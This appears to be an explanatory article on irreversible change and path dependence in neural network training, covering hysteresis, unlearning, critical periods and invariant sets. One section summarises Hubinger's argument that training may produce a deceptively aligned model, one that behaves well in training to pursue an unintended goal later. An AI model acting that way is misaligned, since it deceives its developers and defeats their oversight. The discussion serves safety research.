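# Irreversible change in learning systems: path dependence, lock-in, and whether drift can be bounded or rolled back

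## What it means for a learning system to change irreversibly

A learning system changes itself in response to data. It consists of a state and an update rule. The state is everything that determines how the system behaves now and how it will learn next. For a given input, the state fixes the output or the probability of each possible output. The update rule produces the next state from the current state and new data. Some changes of state are easy to undo and others are hard or impossible to undo. This difference matters most for systems that keep learning after people have come to rely on them.

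Most of a neural network's state consists of weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit responds to each of its inputs. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a single number that measures how badly the network does on its training data. The usual method, gradient descent, computes the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a small step the other way. The length of the step depends on the learning rate. Most practical versions estimate the gradient from a small random batch of data, and many also smooth the path by keeping running averages of past gradients, called the optimizer state. Two networks with the same weights but different optimizer states behave identically now and diverge at the next update, so the optimizer state is part of the network's state. The state also includes the random seed, the position in the training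 data and, for an agent that keeps notes between tasks, those notes.

Fine-tuning is further training of a trained network, usually on a smaller and more specific dataset. It often damages older abilities, because the same weights serve many purposes and a step that lowers the loss on the new data can raise it on the old. Researchers call severe cases catastrophic forgetting. For example, a network that learns the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and then trains only on 5 to 9 will usually lose most of its skill on the first five. Brief retraining may restore that skill, and reloading a saved copy of the weights certainly would, so the change is not necessarily irreversible.

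### An example with one weight

Take a learner whose weights consist of a single number w, with the loss

L(w) = w⁴/4 − w²/2 − hw.

Somebody outside the learner controls h, which one can think of as the pull of the training data towards positive w. With h = 0 the loss has two valleys, with their lowest points at w = −1 and w = 1, and a ridge between them at w = 0. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, use the same double well as part of a worked example. Gradient descent with step size α replaces w at each step by

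w − α(w³ − w − h).

If the steps are small, every starting point to the left of the ridge leads to −1 and every starting point to the right leads to 1. These two low points are attractors, and the set of starting points that lead to an attractor is its basin.

If w starts at −1 with h = 0 and h rises slowly, w has time to settle after each increase. The update leaves w unchanged wherever w³ − w = h. Left of the ridge, w³ − w has a maximum of 2/(3√3), about 0.385, at w = −0.577. While h is below 0.385, the left valley remains and its lowest point moves right as h rises. Once h exceeds 0.385, the left valley disappears and w moves to the other valley, whose lowest point is at about 1.15.

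| Setting of h, in order | Where w settles |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 |
| 0.20 | −0.88 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 |
| 0.40 | 1.16 |
| 0.20 | 1.09 |
| 0 | 1.00 |
| −0.20 | 0.88 |
| −0.38 | 0.63 |
| −0.40 | −1.16 |
| 0 | −1.00 |

When h comes back to 0, w stays at 1. It returns to the left only once h falls below −0.385, where the right valley disappears by the same arithmetic. Leaving took a rise in h of 0.385, and getting back from there takes a fall of 0.77. This is hysteresis: returning a setting to its old value does not return the system to its old state. (Random noise in the updates could also carry w over the ridge, given long enough; the example has none.)

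Suppose we saved a copy of w at −1 before changing h. Loading the copy restores w immediately, whatever the value of h, but whether w stays there depends on h. At h = 0 it stays. At h = 0.4, −1 is no longer a resting place, and with a step size of 0.1 the weight crosses zero after about 170 steps and is nearly back at 1.16 after about 190. Setting h to 0 within those first 170 steps preserves the old state. Otherwise the jump recurs because the copy held w but not the conditions that moved it, which matters when deciding what a checkpoint must contain.

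In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) fine-tuned the open language model Mistral-7B by direct preference optimization, a method that learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as preferred, and varied the coefficient β in its objective. Some runs spent 200 steps at β = 0.01. Others spent 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01. Both groups ended at the same setting, but the average score on three logic questions was +0.29 for the first group and −0.12 for the second, where a positive score means that the model favours the right answer.

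The experiment used only five random seeds, and a paired t-test gave p = 0.032. A bigger problem is that the detour also included twice as much training. Extra steps at h = 0 change nothing in the double well, but 400 steps of preference training at a constant 0.01 might well have lowered the logic score without the excursion. That control would be needed to attribute the loss to the excursion. The scores are also noisy. A single run at 0.01 elsewhere in the same paper reached only +0.04. The result therefore makes hysteresis plausible in this model but doesn't establish it.

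### Four senses of "irreversible"

Someone with a saved copy would call the jump from −1 to 1 reversible, while someone who may only train at h = 0 would call it irreversible. "Irreversible" has at least four meanings in this area, and a change can be irreversible in one sense but reversible in the others.

A change can be irreversible because it loses information, making the earlier state impossible to compute from the present one. In Rolf Landauer's classic 1961 definition, quoted in *The (absence of a) relationship between thermodynamic and logical reversibility*, a device is logically irreversible if its output "does not uniquely define the inputs". The standard example is setting a bit to zero, whatever it held before.

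In theory, gradient descent with small enough steps does not lose information in this sense. L now denotes a bound on how fast the gradient changes from place to place. Lee and colleagues prove that a step is invertible whenever the step size α is below 1/L. If two starting points landed on the same spot, the distance between them would equal α times the size of the difference between their gradients, which is at most αL times that same distance. Since αL is less than 1, the distance must be zero. They also construct the inverse explicitly. If a step on a function f ends at y, it started at the x that minimises ½‖x − y‖² − αf(x).

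The double well has no single bound L, because its gradient changes ever faster with distance from the centre. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) extends the result to such functions, provided that the updates stay inside a region where a bound holds. For the example with α = 0.1 and h between −0.4 and 0.4, the interval from −1.5 to 1.5 satisfies this condition. So a person who knew h at every step could, with exact arithmetic, reverse every update from the right valley back to −1.

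Taking a step uphill does not exactly cancel a step downhill, because the uphill step uses the gradient at the new point. From w = −1 with h = 0.4, one downhill step with step size 0.1 leads to −0.96, and an uphill step from there leads to about −0.992 rather than back to −1. In *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms*, Ziyin, Ren and colleagues (2026) use this mismatch as one measure of a training rule's irreversibility. They show that for a generic rule it vanishes only as the step size goes to zero.

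Rounding error limits even the correct inverse. Near w = 1, with h = 0, each forward step shrinks small distances to 0.8 of their size, so each backward step magnifies an error by 1.25. Over 100 steps, the error grows by a factor of about five billion. Standard double-precision numbers carry roughly sixteen digits, so after about 170 steps of settling, w retains no information about where it started. Real training also uses random batches, and inverting a step requires knowing which batch it used.

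*Notes on Landauer's principle, Reversible Computation and Maxwell's Demon* explains that one can rewrite any deterministic computation as a series of logically reversible steps if the computation may save a copy of its input. One can likewise reverse training by restoring a checkpoint, a saved copy of some or all of the state.

In *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation*, Konduru (2026) calls a method of adaptation "structurally irreversible" if no general procedure restores the original behaviour without a saved copy or retraining. Konduru tested two methods on two language models, of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The first changed the shared weights directly, while the second froze the original weights and kept all the changes in a removable module.

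The outcome measure is the fraction of the KL divergence from the original model that the attempted recovery removed. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when they are equal. The fraction was 0 for direct changes to the weights and 1 for the removable module. These results provide little evidence, because the experiment kept no copy of the original weights when it changed them directly, while the frozen weights under a module are themselves a saved copy. The comparison does illustrate that how easily a change can be undone depends on where it is made.

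In one sense, a change is irreversible if no further learning of a permitted kind can return the system to its earlier state, whether or not anyone could compute that state. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn without anyone resetting their surroundings, defines absorption as entering a state from which "no sequence of admissible actions" leads back to the starting conditions. The same definition applies to a network if training updates take the place of actions.

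Whether a change is irreversible then depends on what counts as admissible. With h fixed at 0, noiseless gradient descent never takes w from 1 to −1. If the trainer may move h, temporarily lowering it below −0.385 once is enough. A claim that a training change is permanent means little unless it specifies the data, settings and methods the trainer may use to reverse it.

Ziyin and colleagues make a related observation about stochastic gradient descent. With a finite data set, each step can reach only finitely many points, and these usually don't include the point that training just left. The exact reverse step therefore often has probability zero. This doesn't rule out returning to a state close to the old one over several steps, which is all that most people want.

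A learning system may be able to return to an earlier state, but doing so may take more computing time, data or money than the original change did, or cause more disruption. In *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) formalize this for planning problems in which an action can have several outcomes. They assign a cost to every action and ask whether an agent can undo a given action within a budget k.

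The running example is a shopping agent. Every action costs 1, except returning a delivered item, which costs 10. Adding an item to the cart either succeeds or fails because the item has sold out. In both cases one further action restores the earlier situation, so the budget is 1. Placing an order costs more to undo. If the order has not shipped, the agent can cancel it, search again and put the item back in the cart, for a total of 3. If it has shipped, the agent must return the item instead of cancelling, which raises the total to 12.

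Even the figure of 12 is optimistic, because the last step of the recovery, adding the item again, can fail any number of times. No finite budget guarantees a return, although the agent will get there eventually if every possible outcome keeps occurring. Canonaco and colleagues therefore keep two budgets, one for the best case and one for the worst, and suggest that an agent should ask a human before any action without an acceptable worst-case budget. The same distinction applies to retraining, where one lucky recovery run is weak evidence of how much a dependable one would require.

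Their model contains no probabilities. *Learning to Undo* (2025) estimates the probability that a reinforcement learner will return to an earlier situation within K steps of taking an action. After each action, the method checks whether the earlier situation recurs within that limit and keeps a running average of the results. This average approaches the true probability where conditions are stable and visits are frequent enough. Reversibility therefore becomes a matter of degree. The method also needs situations to recur exactly, which the weights of a large network practically never do, so applying it to weights would require deciding how close they must come to their earlier values to count as having returned.

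Restoring a learning system's state, even perfectly, does not undo the effects it has already had on the outside world. If an agent has sent an email and a parcel, its operator can reload its earlier weights and wipe its notes, but the email will still be in the recipient's inbox and the parcel will still be on its way. Whether these effects can be reversed depends on the recipient and the parcel service, not on any property of the learner.

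Environmental research has dealt with the same ambiguities for longer. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, examined 91 articles that make substantial use of these concepts and found that 74.7% gave no definition. Where the meaning was clear, researchers used "irreversible" either relative to a scale that matters to people, such as a century, or categorically, for endings like extinction.

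Under the definitions they collected, two people could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether the change in the double well is irreversible. In its fifth assessment report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change called a state irreversible on a given timescale if natural recovery takes substantially longer than reaching the state did. In its sixth, it compared recovery with the timescale of interest instead, so the standard depends on the question being asked rather than on the system's history. Timothy Lenton, writing on tipping points in 2014, counted a change as irreversible if undoing the original push is not enough and recovery takes a larger one. By that definition the jump from −1 to 1 is irreversible, even though h = −0.4 undoes it. Rosier and colleagues, in 2021, kept "permanently irreversible" as a separate term for changes that are harder to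 reverse.

Buhr and colleagues also found that calling a change irreversible in ecology has come to imply that it is bad, since the irreversible changes ecologists describe are mostly losses. That implication does not transfer well to learning systems, because some permanent changes are intended, as when a developer removes private data from a model.

### Change of state and change of behaviour

Lost information, the lack of a route back and the effort of returning all concern the system's state, but people often care only about its behaviour. A system can regain its earlier behaviour without returning to its earlier state, and it can also return to that state and still behave differently.

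Different weights can produce the same behaviour. Swapping two units in the same hidden layer of a network, together with all their incoming and outgoing connections, changes the list of weights but leaves every output the same. A layer of 128 units allows more than 10²¹⁵ such rearrangements. A learner could drift from one to another and never return to its original weights, without any effect on its users.

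Subtler differences can persist between networks with similar test scores. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) trained pairs of small image networks from identical starting weights. One network in each pair learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on the same stream of all ten digits. Within 10,000 shared updates, 16 of 20 pairs matched, meaning both networks scored at least 97% and their accuracies differed by no more than 0.2 percentage points.

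Their internal responses to the same images still differed, by 0.139 on a score where 0 means perfect agreement on the similarity measure. In a longer run with five pairs, the score was 0.190 after 50,000 shared updates. Mutlu says that this shows neither permanence nor hysteresis in the strict sense. The score also mixes the effect of task order with the ordinary sensitivity of training to small disturbances. A baseline measuring how far two networks drift apart when only the shuffling of their data differs would help separate the two.

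At the matching point, the two networks in a pair had equal accuracy but gave different answers on about 3% of test images. Drift, the change in behaviour relative to a reference version, therefore has meaning only when the inputs and the measure are stated.

The leftover differences in state can also affect later learning. Mutlu froze the networks at 10,000 updates and trained a new output layer on each. With 50 labelled examples per digit, the networks that had seen 0 to 4 first scored 0.58 percentage points higher on average. With 500 examples, the gap shrank to 0.09. The effect is small and the networks are tiny by present standards, but this is a measured case of systems that score alike and then learn slightly differently.

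In the opposite case, the behaviour disappears but the state keeps most of what produced it, which is a bigger problem for anyone who wants a change to last. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that try to remove chosen training data from a language model. It calls the forgetting reversible if brief fine-tuning almost restores the model's original performance on that data. In one test on Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model, unlearning cut accuracy on the chosen data from 78.9% to 66.2%, and one pass of fine-tuning on the same data brought it back to about 77%.

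That pass could have taught the material afresh, so the recovery alone does not prove that the model had kept it. But fine-tuning on other data, including unrelated text, also brought performance back, though more slowly, and the model's internal representations had barely changed during the unlearning. Both findings make it more likely that the model had kept the material. A test of its outputs right after the unlearning would have shown a loss, even though most of the knowledge was still in the weights.

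## How the order of training affects the final model

Training is path-dependent if its result depends on the order or details of training as well as on the final data and objective. Some effects of order, such as forgetting an earlier task, are obvious and often short-lived. Differences between two networks matter more if they persist after both go through the same later training. Developers can predict a model from its data and objective alone if such differences disappear, but if they persist, early choices and accidents may determine how the model behaves on inputs that nobody tested.

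### High and low path dependence

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a 2022 post on the Alignment Forum (a site for research on making AI systems do what their developers intend), breaks this question into claims that experiments could settle. A training procedure's inductive biases are its tendencies to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well. The post is mostly about circuits, groups of units and connections inside a network that together do one job, such as capitalising words.

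If a developer trains the same network many times and changes only the random seed, the finished models will be close to interchangeable when path dependence is low. When it is high, they will contain different circuits and treat unfamiliar inputs differently.

If the models do vary, they may spread out smoothly or fall into a few distinct clusters. In one of the post's hypothetical examples, every model answers either yes to all of five related questions or no to all five. A stable cluster would behave like a valley of the double well: the effect of a small intervention during training would fade almost completely, while the effect of one strong enough to push the model over the ridge would last in full.

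According to the post, high path dependence also means that circuits that form early stay in the model and later training builds on them, whereas under low path dependence better circuits often replace them. Training could look path-dependent almost until the end and then turn out not to be, if a powerful circuit developed late and eliminated several competing early ones.

Checks during training are more useful if early circuits survive, because a developer can then inspect a half-trained model, while it is still fairly simple, and trust the result later. If late training replaces those circuits, the inspection reveals little about the finished model. The drawback of high path dependence is that two laboratories that follow nearly the same recipe may get models with different properties.

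Several mechanisms could produce high path dependence. A circuit that already handles part of the task lowers the loss on that part, which shrinks the gradient that would otherwise build an alternative. There may be several stable ways of representing the same facts. Some circuits need many parts that are useless on their own, so training is unlikely to build them unless earlier learning happened to supply the parts.

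As evidence against path dependence, the post cites grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and then, after much more training, switches to a general rule. There may also be only one good way to represent the data. A very large network may have so many low-loss routes between solutions that it rarely gets stuck in a poor one.

The post suggests that all these properties go together but states that this is unproven. If every run learned the same things in the same order and kept them, researchers could predict the finished model from a half-trained one even though all runs came out alike.

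A commenter objected to describing a high or low path-dependence "world", because path dependence is a property of a particular training process, not of machine learning as a whole. Some processes are path-dependent and others may not be. The commenter added that low path dependence is much harder to establish than high path dependence, since it requires showing that two models are equivalent on practically all inputs. Someone replied, accepting the objection and suggesting that path dependence be treated as something developers can influence through their choice of process.

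Pollanen's preference-training experiments support the objection. At β = 0.006, with the same recipe and five seeds for each model, the variance in logic scores was 27 times as high for Mistral-7B as for LLaMA-2-7B. The same recipe can therefore be sensitive to chance with one starting model and nearly insensitive with another.

### The argument about deceptive alignment

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, worked through both cases in the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*. A deceptively aligned model has a long-term goal its developers did not intend, and behaves well in training so that it can pursue that goal later. During training it acts exactly like a model that shares the developers' aim, so which of the two emerges depends on inductive biases rather than on the training data. Hubinger assumes training so varied and demanding that any successful model must fully understand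 what its developers want.

In the high path-dependence case, a model starts by learning proxies, or stand-ins for the real aim. In Hubinger's example, a game-playing agent should collect a gold coin, but the coin always lies at the right-hand edge of the screen, so the agent learns to go right. Once the developers start moving the coin, this proxy fails and training has to change it. What the proxy becomes depends on what else the model has learned by then.

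If the proxies become perfect before the model learns that it is in training, the model ends up with the intended goal. Deception would not lower the loss, so gradient descent does not push the model toward it. Hubinger thinks this order is unlikely when the goal is complex, because improving the proxies and improving the model's knowledge of the world both bring diminishing returns, so training should improve them together. The model will then understand the training process while its proxies are still faulty.

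At that point the model contains more information about what its developers want than its behaviour reflects. Any change that makes its behaviour draw on this information lowers the loss. Training could replace the proxies with a pointer to whatever the developers want, but a pointer can be slightly wrong in many ways, just as a duckling that follows the first thing it sees may end up following a human. Correcting such errors takes many training steps.

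Training could instead extend the proxies into long-term goals. If a model's goal is to collect gold coins for all time, and it has learned how training works, it has a reason to do whatever training rewards now and collect coins later. Hubinger considers this the most likely path because it takes one short step and brings an immediate benefit. Afterwards, the loss no longer depends on which long-term goal the model has. Apart from regularization (penalties that keep a network simple), nothing in training would push that goal towards the intended one, so a proxy from early training could become permanent.

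In the low path-dependence case, the order of training doesn't matter, and Hubinger compares finished models by how simple they are to specify and how fast they run. They all need the same knowledge and ability to plan, so they differ in complexity mainly through their goals. Writing a complicated aim into the weights takes a lot of information, a pointer to that aim takes less, and an arbitrary goal like gold coins takes the least. Simplicity therefore favours deceptive models, because they can have arbitrary goals of this kind.

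A preference for models that use little computation favours honest ones, because a deceptive model has to work out that complying during training serves its goal. Hubinger doubts this preference will help much. In one set of translation models of increasing size, the smallest that could fit the training data had the worst test results. He infers that a strong preference for little computation generalises badly and that developers will move away from it.

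Neither argument is based on an experiment with a deceptive model. The high path-dependence argument depends on how easily training can turn a short-term proxy into a long-term goal, which the talk does not measure. The low path-dependence argument assumes that a network stores its goal as a separate part whose complexity one can compare, but Hubinger expects real models to be messy mixtures. He also makes a partial exception for models that only predict text, since prediction may be simple enough for a model to acquire as a goal fairly directly.

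The argument for deception under high path dependence also requires that the order of learning affects the final model but varies little between training runs. If models perfected their proxies first in some runs but not in others, we should expect a mixture of outcomes rather than deception by default. Hubinger leans slightly towards low path dependence and expects deception either way. He thinks the distinction matters more for the remedy, because if early structure lasts, developers can inspect and correct the proxies before the model becomes deceptive.

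### Critical periods, warm starts and connected solutions

Early training can have lasting effects on a network. In 2019 Achille, Rovere and Soatto trained image classifiers on blurred pictures and then on sharp ones. Networks that switched early recovered, but those that switched later remained less accurate even after many further passes through the sharp pictures. The researchers called the early window a critical period, by analogy with the development of vision in animals. Turning the pictures upside down instead of blurring them had no such effect, so only some kinds of early training data cause a lasting deficit.

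*One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) treats critical periods as a way to save compute. Many training techniques, including some forms of regularization, have little or no benefit after the critical period, so a developer who knew when it ended could switch them off. Earlier work had shown that these periods come early in training, but offered no systematic way to find when they occur.

The effect does not appear everywhere. Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025), in *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, trained models on speech addressed to children and varied when a second language began and when the first one stopped. Models that started the second language later tended to distinguish its sounds better, whereas a critical period would make a late second language harder to learn. Longer exposure to the first language also did not protect it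 from forgetting.

Jordan Ash and Ryan Adams studied warm-starting, in which a network already trained on part of the data continues training on all of it. In their 2020 experiments with image classifiers, warm-started networks fitted the full training set as well as networks trained from scratch but were less accurate on new images. Both groups ended with the same data and objective, and the warm-started networks had more training in total, so undertraining cannot explain the gap. Shrinking the weights towards zero and adding a little noise before training on the new data removed most of the gap.

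Another comment on *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* mentions a similar effect in language models, which Hernandez and colleagues called ossification in *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021). Small models trained first on ordinary text and then on a large amount of code could end up worse at code than models trained on code from the start. Both findings concern plasticity, a trained network's ability to learn something new, and show that the starting point can still matter after a lot of further training.

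Frankle, Dziugaite, Roy and Carbin (2020) tested how far into training the random order of the data still affects where a network ends up. They trained a network for a while, made two copies, and trained each copy to the end with the data in a different random order. They mixed the two sets of final weights in varying proportions and measured the error of each mixture. If the error stays low along the whole straight line between the two sets of weights, the networks are linearly mode connected, which suggests that they lie in the same low-loss region.

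In all but the smallest networks, error usually rose between copies made at the very beginning of training. The rise disappeared if the split came after about 3% of training for a small image classifier, and after about 20% for a larger one. The order of the data could therefore affect which region a network reached, but only early in training. This fits one part of the high path-dependence picture, that early events select a region and later ones do not.

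High loss on the straight line between two networks is weaker evidence that they are separate than the double well might suggest. The double well has only one weight, so the only way across is over the ridge, but with millions of weights there may be a way around it. In 2018 work that Mutlu cites, Draxler and Garipov each found curved low-loss paths between networks that had looked separate.

The cluster a model falls into can still matter for its behaviour. Juneja and colleagues (2022) compared language models fine-tuned to classify sentences and found that they fell into groups. Loss stayed low along a straight line between the weights of two models in the same group, but was higher along a line between models in different groups. On specially designed test sentences, one group largely ignored word order while another relied on syntax. These groups are close to what the 2022 post meant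 by distinct clusters, although the experiment does not show that a model could never move from one group to another.

### Experiments that change the order or the route

Mutlu tested the effect of order directly by comparing pairs of image networks that had the same starting weights and the same final training. The networks in each pair still differed, but this could have been because the original tasks used different digits. Mutlu therefore ran a second version in which both tasks contained all ten digits, upright in one and rotated by 90 degrees in the other. All five pairs reached similar accuracy, and their internal difference score was 0.162, slightly above the 0.139 of the original experiment.

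The difference also showed no sign of fading towards zero with more training. In the five pairs that continued to 50,000 shared updates, the average score rose from 0.153 at 10,000 updates to 0.190 at the end, although this rise is uncertain (p = 0.060).

The study still has no baseline for how much results ordinarily vary by chance, but one smaller result does not depend on one, because chance should favour neither order. With 50 labelled examples per digit, networks that had seen digits 0 to 4 first had a small advantage, which persisted when Mutlu averaged over five restarts of the new output layer and held in 15 of 20 pairs (p = 0.011). The evidence is modest because Mutlu tried four amounts of labelled data and the advantage was clear only at this one.

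Mutlu also tested a possible cause. The networks used ReLU units, which output zero and pass back no gradient when their input is negative, so a unit that is always inactive stops learning. LeakyReLU units keep a small slope for negative inputs. Some LeakyReLU runs became unstable at the original learning rate, so Mutlu reran both versions at a lower one. The two had almost equal difference scores at 10,000 updates, but by 50,000 the averages were 0.155 for ReLU and 0.115 for LeakyReLU. Disagreement on individual images was 1.4% with LeakyReLU and 2.6% with ReLU.

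All five pairs moved in the same direction, but the tests gave p = 0.097 and p = 0.0625. The second value is the lowest a Wilcoxon signed-rank test can give with five pairs, so that test could not have reached the usual threshold of 0.05. More pairs would settle whether the effect is real. Even if it is, inactive units cannot fully explain it, because most of the difference remained with LeakyReLU.

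Training order leaves a detectable trace in language models. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025, *Fresh in memory*) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on six sets of questions about famous people, one set after another. They replaced the names with random strings so the model could not use what it already knew about the people. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity, to distinguish people in the first set from people in the last. The probe was right more than 90% of the time on people who were not in its own training data.

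They then trained the model for 30 more epochs, or passes through the data, on all six sets mixed together. Nothing in this training rewarded the model for keeping the sets apart. The probe's accuracy fell to about 63%, mostly in the first few epochs, where guessing would give 50%. On a model trained only on mixed data, the probe scored 50%. Mutlu's experiment lacks this kind of baseline.

The researchers suggest that nothing pushes gradient descent to remove a distinction that does not interfere with the task. It is less clear what the trace measures. When they retrained the model on one early set, that set moved to the most recent position, which suggests the trace measures recency. But the trace also survived the mixed training, in which all six sets were equally recent. A model can also use this information. After fine-tuning on examples, it reported the training stage of unseen names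 with about 80% accuracy.

Pollanen's experiment also tests whether the route affects behaviour, but less cleanly, because the detour through β = 0.02 doubled the amount of training. Logic scores fell, but so did scores for following a required format (from −0.76 to −1.02) and for resisting false claims (from −0.75 to −1.71, not a significant difference, p = 0.109). A decline on all three measures could just as well come from too much training as from the detour itself.

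Pollanen also describes a larger β as stronger pressure towards the preferred answers. But in the usual derivation of the method, β weights a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so a larger value keeps the model closer to where it started. Even a clean result would therefore not show whether the detour had pushed the model harder or held it back.

A better-controlled test, on networks for studying flames, showed no sign of hysteresis. In *Unsupervised Neural-Implicit Laser Absorption Tomography for Quantitative Imaging of Unsteady Flames*, Molnar, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained networks to reconstruct temperature and water vapour from laser measurements. The loss had one term for agreement with the measurements and another for smoothness, balanced by a weight γ. Ten networks trained at γ = 10⁻⁸ throughout. Ten others started at 10⁻¹⁰ and ten at 10⁻⁶, and both of these groups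 switched to 10⁻⁸ halfway through.

After the switch, the networks quickly began to follow the same course as those trained at 10⁻⁸ throughout, and they finished with about the same values for both parts of the loss. The detour replaced ordinary training instead of adding to it, which avoids the confound in Pollanen's comparison. But comparing losses is a coarse test. Mutlu's paired networks matched in accuracy while their internal responses differed, and Molnar and colleagues did not compare internal responses. Their result rules out a lasting effect on the quantities they cared about, for one kind of network and one range of γ.

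### How weights can record history without changing the output

A network with two weights, a and b, shows how such a hidden trace can arise. Its output for an input x is abx, so only the product ab affects the output. Task A requires ab = 2 and task B requires ab = 6. If c is the required product and r = ab − c is the error, gradient descent on the loss r²/2 with step size α replaces a by a − αrb and b by b − αra. Each step therefore multiplies a² − b² by 1 − α²r².

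With very small steps, this factor is so close to 1 that a² − b² stays constant throughout training. If the weights start at a = 2 and b = 1, which solves task A, then a² − b² is 3. Training on task B moves the weights to about a = 2.77 and b = 2.16. Training on A again returns the weights to 2 and 1, because no other pair of positive weights has a product of 2 and a difference of squares of 3.

With α = 0.05, however, the same round trip ends at about a = 1.93 and b = 1.04. The output is exactly as before, but the round trip has changed the weights, and this affects later learning. The product responds to a given error at a rate proportional to a² + b², which has fallen from 5 to about 4.79, so the network will start learning its next task slightly more slowly.

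*Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs* (Ger and Barak, 2026) derives this kind of result for a simple class of recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back as input. In the linear case, ten numbers describe how the network learns, but only four of them affect its output. Ger and Barak trained one such network on task A, then B, then A again. Under plain gradient descent, all ten numbers returned to their earlier values, because training conserves a matrix that plays the same role as a² − b².

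Adding noise to the training targets broke the conservation. The four visible numbers barely changed, but the hidden ones drifted. The paper reports that in nonlinear networks, the hidden numbers retain the effects of earlier training more readily, even without this noise. Since practical networks are nonlinear and train on noisy batches, complete recovery is likely to be the exception.

Two networks can differ in ways that do not affect their behaviour until training resumes. Ger and Barak built two networks with the same four visible numbers but different hidden ones. The networks' outputs were identical, even with noise added to the inputs. When both started to learn a new task, one got stuck on a long plateau and the other did not. No test of their behaviour before the new training would have revealed this difference.

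Researchers can even write such a record deliberately. Kerr Winter and Janssen (2026), in *Cyclic perturbations encode memories in trained neural networks without loss of performance*, repeatedly displaced all the weights of a trained network and let gradient descent settle them again. After enough cycles, displacements up to the size they had used became reversible, while larger ones still moved the weights permanently. They could then recover the size of the earlier displacements by finding the size at which permanent movement began. The procedure did not measurably change the network's performance on unseen data from its original task.

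### Evidence that runs follow the same course

The evidence for low path dependence comes mostly from comparing many runs of the same kind of model. One example is induction heads, which appear reliably across random seeds. These are parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that whatever followed it then will follow again. A researcher involved in their discovery commented under *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* that they form suddenly and at around the same point in training across a range of model sizes and designs, though the timing is very sensitive to how a model encodes the positions of words.

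Later work extends this to broader behaviour. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) finds that models go through similar phases of behaviour during training. It introduces a set of models with six seeds for each of three architectures, all trained on the same text, with 73 checkpoints from every run. *Humans and transformer LMs* (2026) finds that models also learn grammar in a consistent order across runs. They learned which verbs take an object within the first 100 steps, distinctions between classes of verbs after that, and relative clauses only after more than 1,000 steps.

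These studies leave the order of the data to chance. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares random order with three systematic ones, based on the age at which people learn words, on word frequency and on the variety of verbs. Training went through the same broad phases in every case, but the curricula changed how long each phase lasted and how stable learning was.

If models reliably learn things in the same order, this removes one source of path dependence, because early events that never vary cannot make runs diverge. It also makes it easier to argue as Hubinger does, from a typical sequence of learning. But the order may still matter. If every run learns A before B, comparing the runs cannot show what would have happened if B had come first.

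Training runs that go through the same broad phases can also produce models that behave very differently. McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the output layer. On ordinary test sentences, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first does not imply the second, their scores ranged from 0% to 66%. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* cites this study as evidence for high path dependence.

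## States that further training cannot leave

Some parts of a network can enter absorbing states, which the update rule cannot leave, so training on more data changes nothing. These states are more permanent than a valley of the double well, which w can leave if the data changes. They are also more permanent than an unwanted rule, which a network can often replace with a better one if its developers supply the right data.

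### Neurons that stay at zero and neurons that stay identical

*Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) defines an invariant set of stochastic gradient descent as a set of weight settings that training never leaves once it enters, whatever the learning rate, batch size or random choice of batches. The paper describes two kinds that occur throughout ordinary networks.

Gradient training cannot move a hidden neuron's incoming weight u and outgoing weight v if both are zero and its activation function σ satisfies σ(0) = 0, as in most modern networks. For an input x, the neuron adds vσ(ux) to the output. The gradient for v is proportional to σ(ux), which is zero when u = 0, and the gradient for u is proportional to v. Both gradients are therefore zero on every batch. If the neuron has a bias, that must be zero too. If only one of the two weights is zero, its gradient can be nonzero,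 so training can move it.

Two neurons in the same layer can also get stuck as copies of each other. If they have the same incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights, they respond identically to every input and receive identical updates, so they remain copies after every batch.

Both cases follow from symmetry. If the weights of two identical neurons move apart, reversing the direction of that move swaps the neurons but leaves the loss unchanged. A smooth loss with this symmetry has zero slope in that direction where the neurons are identical, so the gradient cannot separate them. For the neuron at zero, the corresponding symmetry is flipping the signs of u and v together. This leaves vσ(ux) unchanged if σ(−z) = −σ(z), and Chen and colleagues prove that this condition need only hold approximately near zero.

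A network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons has 200 invariant sets of the zero kind and 9,900 of the identical kind. Random starting weights practically never lie in any of these sets, so the sets matter only if training moves the weights towards them.

### How noise can pull a network in

Chen and colleagues show that noise can be enough to draw training toward such a set, even if the loss there is not low. This noise is the difference between the gradient on a random batch and the gradient on all the data. The symmetry argument applies to each training example separately, so the noise pushing weights away from the set is zero on the set and grows in proportion to the distance near it.

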